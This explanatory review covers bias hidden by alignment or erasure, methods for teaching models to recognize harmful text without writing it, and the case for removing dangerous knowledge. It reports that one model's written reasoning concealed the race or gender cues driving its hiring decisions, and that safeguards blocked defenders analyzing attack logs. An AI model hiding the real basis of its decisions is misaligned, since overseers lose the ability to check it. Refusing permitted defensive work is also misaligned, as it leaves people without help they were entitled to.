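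If a moderation model is penalized whenever its reasoning mentions a slur, a stereotype or a coded meaning, it might still label posts correctly but stop explaining, for example, that "cosmopolitan" can be code for "Jewish". A moderator could then no longer check why it had flagged a post.

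## Does making a model less aware of race or gender hide its bias?

Making a model less aware of race or gender can hide its bias. A model that treats "black" only as a color may reject racial stereotypes when asked about them openly but still reproduce them in an indirect test. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's gender can still disadvantage women, and deleting gender from the records makes the disadvantage harder to measure. But in some hiring tests, erasing the model's internal representations of race and gender removed nearly all the unequal treatment. The outcome seems to depend on whether those representations cause the unequal treatment or help prevent it.

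### Asking openly and asking indirectly

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, a base model without alignment training and the aligned chat model. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative traits. The prompts came in pairs, matched for length and wording:

- An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other.
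- An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman".

A model with no preference would link black with the bad word in about 50% of implicit prompts. A model that rejects the stereotypes would agree with almost none of the explicit prompts.

| Measure | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
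| Implicit: links black with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Anyone who asked only the explicit questions would conclude that alignment had nearly eliminated the bias.

Some of the change may come from the aligned model being better at following instructions. Both of the base model's scores are fairly close to 50%, the score expected from random answers. Sun and colleagues always used the model's most likely answer, so even a slight preference for pairing black with "grenade" would produce that pairing every time. The rise to 91.4% shows that the association became more consistent, but not necessarily stronger.

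### Race or color?

"Black" and "white" are also color words, so a model might pair black with "grenade" because many weapons are dark, or with "tragic" because black is the color of mourning. Sun and colleagues checked this with two more sets of implicit prompts. When they told the aligned model to consider black and white purely as colors, it linked black with the bad word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When they replaced the colors with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it linked the Black names with the bad words 38.5% of the time, and the white names with them more often.

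These results largely support the objection. The aligned model seems to treat an ambiguous "black" as a color, and it doesn't show the stereotype when the words clearly refer to people. The 91.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that alignment makes a model more prejudiced against Black people. Sun and colleagues defend their measure by counting an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the intention behind it. A Black user who sees "black" next to "guilty" has reason to object even if the model represented only a color.

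The same habit could also make a model worse at recognizing bias. A model that reads an ambiguous "black" as a color might miss a racist post that exploits the ambiguity, just as it might miss a coded use of "cosmopolitan". Sun and colleagues suggest that suppressing sensitive concepts can reduce a model's ability to detect bias, but they tested the associations that models produce, not whether models can detect bias in a text.

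### Reading the meaning from the activations

To find out how the models represented "black" and "white", Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. This method copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. They first ran the implicit prompts and saved the activations for the two words at each layer. Then they asked the model whether the word "something" referred to race or color, and replaced the activation for "something" with a saved one. If the saved activation represented a race, the model should become more likely to answer "race".

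Their race-blind score is

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

where ΔP is the change in an answer's probability, averaged over the layers. Suppose patching raises the probability of "color" from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowers that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.36. The score is then 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19. A positive score means that the activation points toward color, and a negative one means that it points toward race.

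| Words in the implicit prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model left both meanings, color and race, open. The aligned model associated the ambiguous words with color and the names strongly with race. Alignment had therefore made the model treat unclear cases as being about color, without making it less aware of race in general.

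### Putting race back

Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model has learned to avoid stereotypes only when it represents "black" and "white" as races rather than colors. To test this, they copied the model's activations for those two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts.

Replacing activations reduced implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell most, from 90.0% to 57.5%, and the association with guilt fell from 100% to 82.5%. The researchers replaced activations in ten consecutive layers at a time. This worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, perhaps because the model had already used the color meaning to choose its answer.

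The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they tuned only the early layers. When they tuned the late layers or all of them, the model made positive remarks without giving an answer in about 17% of responses to a separate set of questions, up from 0.7% before tuning.

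Copying activations gives better evidence of cause than fine-tuning does, because it changes only how the model represents two words. The fine-tuning examples also contained statements about discrimination, such as that corporate bias affects how Black and white employees experience workplace policies, so training on them could make a model more careful about discrimination as well as more aware of race. Even with the copied activations, implicit bias stayed well above 50%, so race awareness accounts for only part of the bias.

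A larger problem is that Sun and colleagues studied the mechanism in the 8B model, which did not show the contrast they wanted to explain. The aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Repeating the injection in the 70B model would be a much stronger test.

When a prompt states a person's race, alignment can make a model respond to it more. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten matched pairs of base and aligned models, alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage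 for disabled candidates.

The base models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, so their small demographic effects may partly reflect near-random choices, like the base scores in the word tests. The disability penalty is harder to explain this way. In the one model family with fully open training data, the safety examples included less text advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. Alignment may have taught the models less about discrimination against disabled people.

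### A hiring model that never sees gender

Long before chatbots, computer scientists debated whether a system could be fair by ignoring a protected attribute such as race or gender, an approach called fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through "redundant encodings" among the practices a definition of fairness should rule out. A redundant encoding is another feature that reveals the attribute. In redlining, for example, a bank refuses loans in certain neighborhoods and so excludes a racial group without recording anyone's race.

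Such features, also called proxies, are common. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that omitting the attribute reduces explicit bias but does not prevent discrimination through proxies.

In a made-up example, 100 women and 100 men apply to a company, and all are equally good at the job. The developer deletes gender from the data before training a model. The model learns from past decisions to invite 60% of applicants with an unbroken career to interview, and 20% of those with a career gap. Forty of the women and ten of the men have a gap.

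| Applicants | Invited, unbroken career | Invited, career gap | Total invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 44 |
| 100 men | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 56 |

The model invites 12 more men than women, although it has never received anyone's gender.

An auditor who knows each applicant's gender can calculate this difference as 56% − 44% = 12 points. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) calls it the demographic disparity and examines what happens when an auditor has to estimate it from proxies. Without gender labels, the auditor in the example sees only that 90 of 150 applicants without career gaps and 10 of 50 with gaps got invitations. If the auditor guesses that everyone with a gap is a woman and everyone else is a man, the estimated disparity is 60% − 20% = 40 points, more than three times the true figure.

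Suppose the auditor also learns from a survey how common career gaps are among women and among men. The 90 invitations in the first group could still include all 60 women or none, and the 10 in the second group could all have gone to women or all to men. The company may therefore have invited anywhere from 0 to 70 women, so the disparity could be anywhere from 100 points in favor of men to 40 points in favor of women. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) develops methods for calculating such ranges. An auditor who knew that the model used only career gaps could calculate the exact disparity, but real models use many features.

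Auditors don't always need a demographic label for every applicant. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses a small, separate labeled dataset to estimate each group's share of the accepted and rejected applicants, without having to guess any individual's group correctly.

European law now makes it easier to collect such labels. A new article of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* from the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

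A developer can therefore leave gender out of a model's inputs but keep it in the audit records. Gender bias becomes hard to measure only when the developer deletes gender from both.

### Erasing gender from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested unawareness using almost 400,000 online biographies. They trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. One classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would see an even higher proportion of men.

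The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". Accuracy stayed about the same and the differences between men and women shrank, but they remained large in some occupations. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The occupation classifier also gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone.

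Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase gender from the representations of the same kind of biographies, rather than deleting words, and then retrained the final layer that predicts occupations. For each occupation, they compared the share of men the classifier identified correctly with the share of women. The gender gap in the table is a type of average of these differences over all occupations, so a gap of 0.184 means a typical difference of about 18 percentage points.

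| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, erasure roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by almost six points. The researchers could measure the smaller gap only because they still had a gender label for every biography.

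INLP ran for 300 rounds on BERT and may have removed more than it needed to. But any method that erases gender completely must lose some information about occupations. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that a person's occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy in this dataset, because some occupations are mostly male or mostly female. If a representation identified every occupation perfectly, anyone could use it to guess gender at least that well, so pushing gender prediction below 62% requires mistakes about occupations.

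Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the strength of such a correlation in a test on tweets. Their classifier predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and they erased information about whether its author used African American English or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among positive and negative tweets, erasure lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of negative ones were in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from using dialect as a shortcut rather than from judging sentiment.

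### When erasing race and gender helps

The best evidence for erasure in current language models comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. Warnings against discrimination in the prompts worked well in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

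Karvonen and Marks found one direction for race and one for gender, using synthetic examples, and changed the activations along each direction v:

x′ = x − (v · x − b)v

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along v. If those averages are 1 and 3, the method sets every activation's value along v to 2. Ordinary projection would set it to 0, a value that later layers might never have processed. In early trials, setting it to 0 severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. Using the midpoint lowered their MMLU scores by 1.1 and 3.7 points, and two other models' scores by less than half a point.

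After the edit, interview rates differed by less than 2.5% in every test and usually by less than 1%. The edit also worked when the only signal of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from a different dataset. Deleting names from a résumé would have left the college's name on it. The edit could block this proxy because the models apparently used the college to infer race. It would not help in the career-gap example, where the model penalizes the gap itself and can do so without representing gender.

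The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor would have seen the difference by comparing interview rates between groups, but not by reading the reasoning.

A later audit of six open-weight models, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), also traced unequal treatment mainly to explicit demographic labels. But the bias went the other way, with certain wording in job advertisements lowering the models' scores for women and non-white candidates. A developer therefore can't fix such bias by assuming it always favors the same group.

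These hiring results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. In the hiring tests, the models used their representation of race to treat people unequally, so neutralizing it helped. In the word tests, the aligned model linked "black" with weapons while representing it as a color, and making the model represent race reduced the association. Neither study tried its intervention on the other's task, which would help check this explanation.

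Karvonen and Marks didn't test whether an edited model could still recognize discrimination in someone else's decisions. They weren't trying to remove all knowledge of race and gender, and they expect that a model might still know, for instance, common stereotypes about nurses. In case the edited model is worse at recognizing discrimination, a company could use it to screen résumés and use the original model to look for discriminatory language.

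### When toxicity filters remove people and dialects

Developers who mean only to suppress toxicity can also make a model worse at handling language by or about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium, including fine-tuning on non-toxic text and steering with a toxicity classifier. They then tested the model on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

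Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. One detoxification method, at a high strength, raised that ratio to almost 400. The classifier-based method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Human raters found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when continuing a tweet in African American English.

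Xu and colleagues blame the labels in toxicity datasets. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words for minority groups become associated with toxicity. The detoxification methods then suppress the dialect and the group names along with the abuse. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, as an example of the harm. The models and methods are old, but a newer method trained on similarly biased labels could have the same problem.

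Filters can have a similar effect on training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping out harmful text. Recent reports tend to describe their filters vaguely, and they list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention any filters.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then applied seven filters to web pages collected in August 2024 and counted mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They divided these people into a Western group and a postcolonial group, which included ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

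| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscenities | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of hate speech terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
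| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Each of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of some group of women at a higher rate than mentions of any other group. But women's share of all mentions fell only slightly, from about 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% after the obscenity list, the harshest of the five. The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often, and the stricter one raised women's share to about 24.7%. They were poor substitutes for a toxicity filter, because the one based on Wikipedia kept at least 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

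The losses were also uneven within each group. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of the five most common occupations before filtering. A developer may want to remove pornography, but the list of hate speech terms is a greater concern for a model that has to discuss racism. Its most frequent match was "slave", and a filter that drops every sentence containing that word will also drop histories of slavery and its abolition.

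## Can a model learn to recognize harmful text without learning to write it?

A model can learn to recognize toxicity from toxic text while learning much less about how to write such text. In an experiment with a small model, this approach led to better recognition than leaving the toxic text out or training on it normally. The approach seems less likely to work for dangerous technical procedures, because a model may need the same facts to judge a procedure as to write it.

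### Reading harmful words without predicting them

Wang and colleagues call their method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG). A classifier first labels the text as high-risk or low-risk, and the model then trains to minimize

L = −Σ [lᵢ f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where lᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other. Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary prediction loss. For high-risk tokens, the function f replaces it in one of two ways:

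- In the masked variant, f is 0. This is the loss masking that Rathi and Radford applied to medical words.
- In the penalty variant, f is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the token. The loss then grows as the model makes the token more likely.

In both variants the high-risk tokens still serve as context for the low-risk tokens that follow.

Suppose one forum user writes "Cosmopolitans own every bank" and another replies "Stop blaming Jews". The classifier labels the first sentence high-risk and the reply low-risk.

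| Word | Risk | What the masked variant trains the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitans | High | Nothing |
| own | High | Nothing |
| every | High | Nothing |
| bank | High | Nothing |
| Stop | Low | Expect an objection |
| blaming | Low | Treat the first sentence as an accusation |
| Jews | Low | Connect "cosmopolitans" with Jews |

If the model gives "Jews" a probability of 0.01, that word adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. The model can raise the probability by representing "cosmopolitans" in the first sentence as a reference to Jews, so training adjusts the weights that process that sentence to do this. The model learns the code from the reply, without being rewarded for writing the accusation.

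The penalty variant also lowers the probability of the accusation itself. If the model gives "bank" a probability of 0.5 after "Cosmopolitans own every", the word adds 0.69 to the loss. Lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces this to 0.11, but the model may then also assign "bank" a lower probability in harmless sentences about ownership.

The method needs harmless text that depends on the harmful text. If the second user had replied "Good morning, everyone", the model would have learned nothing about the code. The method also needs a classifier that flags the first sentence. Many toxicity classifiers would miss it, and the model would then learn to write the accusation through ordinary training.

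### Adding toxic Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. The researchers took a version saved shortly before the end of training and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing some documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. The Reddit documents contained about 212 million tokens, of which a classifier rated 97 million as belonging to harmless sentences, 81 million to possibly toxic ones and 34 million to definitely toxic ones. Almost half the text in the rejected documents was therefore harmless, and training on it with SLUNG could teach the model what the rest meant.

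To measure recognition, the researchers trained linear probes on the last layer to separate toxic from harmless comments in Civil Comments. To measure production, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective. They trained each model three times, except the control, the original OLMo.

| Model | Reddit text in training | Recognition | Toxic writing |
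|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Worst | Least |
| Low-risk | Harmless sentences only | No gain from the added text | Less than the toxic model |
| Toxic | All sentences, trained normally | Better than the control | Most |
| Masked SLUNG | All, with no loss on possibly or definitely toxic sentences | Better than the toxic model | Less than the toxic model |
| Penalty SLUNG | All, with a penalty on definitely toxic sentences | Better than the toxic model | Less than the toxic model |

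The 4chan experiment left open whether models had learned from the abuse or only from the style of forum posts. Training the low-risk model on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve its recognition of harmful text, so the style alone was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because the low-risk model was trained on less than half as much Reddit text as the toxic model.

More surprisingly, the SLUNG models beat the toxic model, which had read the same posts. In ordinary training, the activations for a toxic word have to help predict both the next toxic word and any later text. With masking, they only have to help predict the later text, which may produce a clearer representation of what the word means. But the probes read only the last layer, where activations normally serve to choose the next word. Probes on earlier layers could show whether the SLUNG models had learned more about toxicity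 or had just made the information easier to read in the last layer. The researchers also did not ask the models directly whether a comment was toxic, as a moderator would.

The advantage remained after instruction tuning, which improved recognition in all the models. In a shorter experiment, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the toxic model and the masked SLUNG model. It also made the masked model's writing more toxic, though much less so than the toxic model's. Masking therefore weakens the connection between reading abuse and writing it but doesn't eliminate it. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, and even harmless replies in an abusive thread can teach a model how such threads go.

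None of the methods made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but the penalty variant did worse than masking on harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14 (lower is better). The control, which had trained on no added Reddit text, scored 18.78. Penalizing the possibly toxic sentences as well made the model slightly worse, so the researchers trained on those normally. The penalty's sensitivity to false alarms matters because toxicity classifiers often flag harmless posts in African American English. Masking those posts would give the model less training in writing the dialect, but penalizing them would train it to avoid the dialect.

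### Discussing people without naming them

The probes tested recognition. A second experiment came closer to testing discussion, although it concerned invented authors rather than toxicity. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on statements about these authors' lives and books, treating their names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the model questions, such as what a particular author was best known for, and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

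| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Normal | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Penalty SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models usually wrote "she" or "he" instead and still gave many of the right facts. A moderation model that worked this way could explain a slur without repeating it. But the masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the normally trained one, so learning to avoid the names had reduced its knowledge or its ability to express it.

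### Labeling sentences as good or bad

An older approach, called conditional training, lets the model learn to write toxic text, but only after a signal. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence in the training data. The model learned what kind of sentence follows each marker. When someone uses the model, the system starts the text with the "good" marker.

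The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of a model's output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Both kinds of model scored about the same on general language tests. A penalty like SLUNG's also reduced toxicity but badly damaged the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. SLUNG's penalty variant may have avoided such damage because it penalized less than 1% of the training text.

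Korbak and colleagues did not report a test of toxicity recognition, but a conditionally trained model should contain a detector. For any sentence x, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | x) = P(x | bad) P(bad) / [P(x | bad) P(bad) + P(x | good) P(good)]

If 5% of sentences are bad, and the model assigns a certain sentence 100 times as much probability after the "bad" marker as after the "good" one, the probability that the sentence is bad is (100 × 0.05) / (100 × 0.05 + 0.95), or 84%. The same knowledge makes the model easy to misuse, since anyone who controls the marker can ask for toxic text. A company can block the "bad" marker if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

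*Safety Pretraining* used a related method, in which the model learned to predict a harmfulness tag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared models that saw a "quarantine" marker throughout a set of training documents. After later training on risky advice, a model trained with no loss on the marker was markedly safer than one that had learned to predict it. The paper describes the reason as poorly understood. A developer who leaves out this loss also loses a convenient detector, because the marker's probability can't be used to estimate harm if the model never learned to predict the marker.

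### Confining a subject to removable parts

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, separate subjects by where a model stores them. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how to change the weight to lower the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

w ← w − η · m · g

where w is a weight, g its gradient, η the step size, and m a mask that is 1 if the text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. For a text about viruses, m is 1 only in a part of the network that the developer has set aside. After training, the developer deletes that part.

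Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and then trained it on two texts about hazardous biology. Its loss on other such texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the deleted part had learned more than how to predict those tokens. The researchers call this absorption. Once one part of the network handles some virology, it also helps predict related text, so training puts less pressure on the other parts to learn it.

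Absorption makes the method less dependent on complete labels than filtering is. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When only half the training data was labeled, a filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The modular model, with the relevant modules switched off, did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60%. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

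The removal is also fairly durable. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined knowledge of biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted that part. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover the knowledge, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model whose knowledge of biology had been removed with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 50. Confining the knowledge made training about 5% less efficient.

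These three methods require training a model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, which moves knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject and then removes them. Removing them from a version of Qwen3.5 lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 80.8% to 32.4%. After further training on ordinary instructions, its accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

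That comparison favors REX in one respect, because Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts during the further training and removed them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep improving a model, but it doesn't show how well the public version would resist further training by an outsider, who has no experts to reattach. Removing the experts also lowered accuracy in related subjects, as RMU does. Across the three models tested, biology and health made up 15% of MMLU's questions but at least 57% of the loss in accuracy.

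None of these four studies tested whether a model could still recognize harmful text after the removal. The first three measured prediction loss, and REX used multiple-choice questions. Recognition would probably suffer about as much as it does after filtering. Unlike SLUNG, which separates reading from writing, gradient routing puts everything the model learns from a harmful text, including how to understand it, in the same removable part.

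A developer can avoid that loss by keeping both versions. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete model to trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and the reduced one to everyone else. A moderation team could also use the complete model. Cloud and colleagues propose monitoring when the removable part becomes strongly active, so it might also serve as a detector. In REX, the router gave the added experts 65% to 76% of the weight on hazardous biology texts, and at most about 20% on general text. That difference would help identify the subject, but a farmer's question about anthrax might activate the same experts as an attacker's.

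### How far can the separation go?

A model that can recognize abuse may be easier to retrain to write it. A SLUNG model that already connects "cosmopolitans" with Jews would only have to learn to use the word, while a filtered model would also have to learn the connection. Wang and colleagues left resistance to jailbreaks for future work and did not measure resistance to retraining. A simple test would be to fine-tune their five models on the same abusive posts and count how many each needs before it writes abuse readily.

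O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made a chat model only slightly more resistant to retraining, so a developer who lets a model read such text under a masked loss may not lose much protection. Filtering protected much better against relearning biothreat facts, so letting a model read those under a masked loss would risk losing more protection.

Technical knowledge also raises a problem that no change to the loss can fully solve. A model that can judge every step of a dangerous procedure can be used to find the procedure, even if it would never have written the steps unprompted. Similarly, someone opening a lock with ten dials of ten positions each may need up to 10 billion attempts if they can only test whole combinations, but at most 100 if they can tell whether each dial is right. A model that gives one verdict on a whole request reveals much less, but it is also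 less useful to an expert who wants to know why a protocol is dangerous.

A developer might try to teach a model facts in only one direction, such as from the name of a bacterium to its effects. A reviewer who sees the name needs to know what the bacterium does, while an attacker may start with the desired effect and need the name. The SLUNG models in the author experiment learned something similar, since they could go from a name to the facts but seldom wrote the name. A model that can reason may still find the name by listing candidates and checking each one, much as Li, Tang and colleagues' filtered model could work backwards from the known effects of drugs.

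Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce that harm. Roland and colleagues likewise write that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted capabilities that overlap substantially.

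## When is removing the knowledge worth the loss?

Removing knowledge makes most sense when anyone can modify the model, misuse could be catastrophic, and the people who need the knowledge can get it elsewhere. It makes least sense when the model is used to recognize the concept its developer wants to remove. Between these extremes, a developer can often suppress the knowledge in one model and keep it in another.

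### The case for removal

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off any filter around it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised similar concerns in a July 2026 statement. Developers can't easily guard or monitor open-weight models, and they can't withdraw them after release. Amodei worries most about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might work quickly while a defense against the resulting disease would take years. But he opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

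Safeguards can fail in closed models too. Roland and colleagues point out that refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it, and that developers have to retune them for every release. Removing the knowledge also limits the damage if someone steals the weights. An attacker with the right documents can teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, but filtering has lasted longer than unlearning in most tests.

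The case for filtering is weaker when a model can search the web, because filtered models can still use facts in their prompt. Filtering then helps most with knowledge that is hard to find or put together.

### The case for keeping it

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give three main reasons to doubt that unlearning can control dangerous capabilities:

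- The same knowledge can help or harm. A security team needs detailed information about software flaws, and so does an attacker.
- A model may rebuild a capability by combining harmless facts that it still has.
- Removal can create blind spots in the model's own safety mechanisms. A model that no longer understands a type of security flaw might fail to notice it in new code, or fail to avoid it when writing code.

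The third reason is the most relevant to recognition. Barez and colleagues argue for it but don't test it, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Filtering out toxic text made models worse at detecting toxicity, but models without medical knowledge could still recognize medicine as a subject.

Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. After autonomous AI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's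 chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't use tools that refuse to examine malicious material during an attack.

The commercial models may well have been able to analyze the logs, so the incident is evidence against overly broad blocking rather than against removing knowledge. Removal could still have left the defenders with fewer options, because a provider can lift a block for a customer it trusts but can't quickly teach a model a subject it never learned.

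Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies made a broader case that month in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of open weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also expect openness to let more researchers find flaws and build safeguards. Amodei replied that broad access might just as easily favor attackers, depending on the field.

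That disagreement depends largely on how fast defenders can act. A security team can fix a software flaw soon after a model finds it, but knowing how a virus spreads doesn't immediately produce a vaccine. The letter's main example is computer security and Amodei's is biology, so each side may be right about its own example. Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, while several signatories publish open ones or sell the chips that run them.

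### Comparing the gain with the loss

A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. Removal is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₂) × H > B

where p₁ is the chance that someone uses the model to cause a particular harm if it keeps the knowledge, p₂ is the chance after removal, H is the size of the harm, and B is the value that legitimate users lose.

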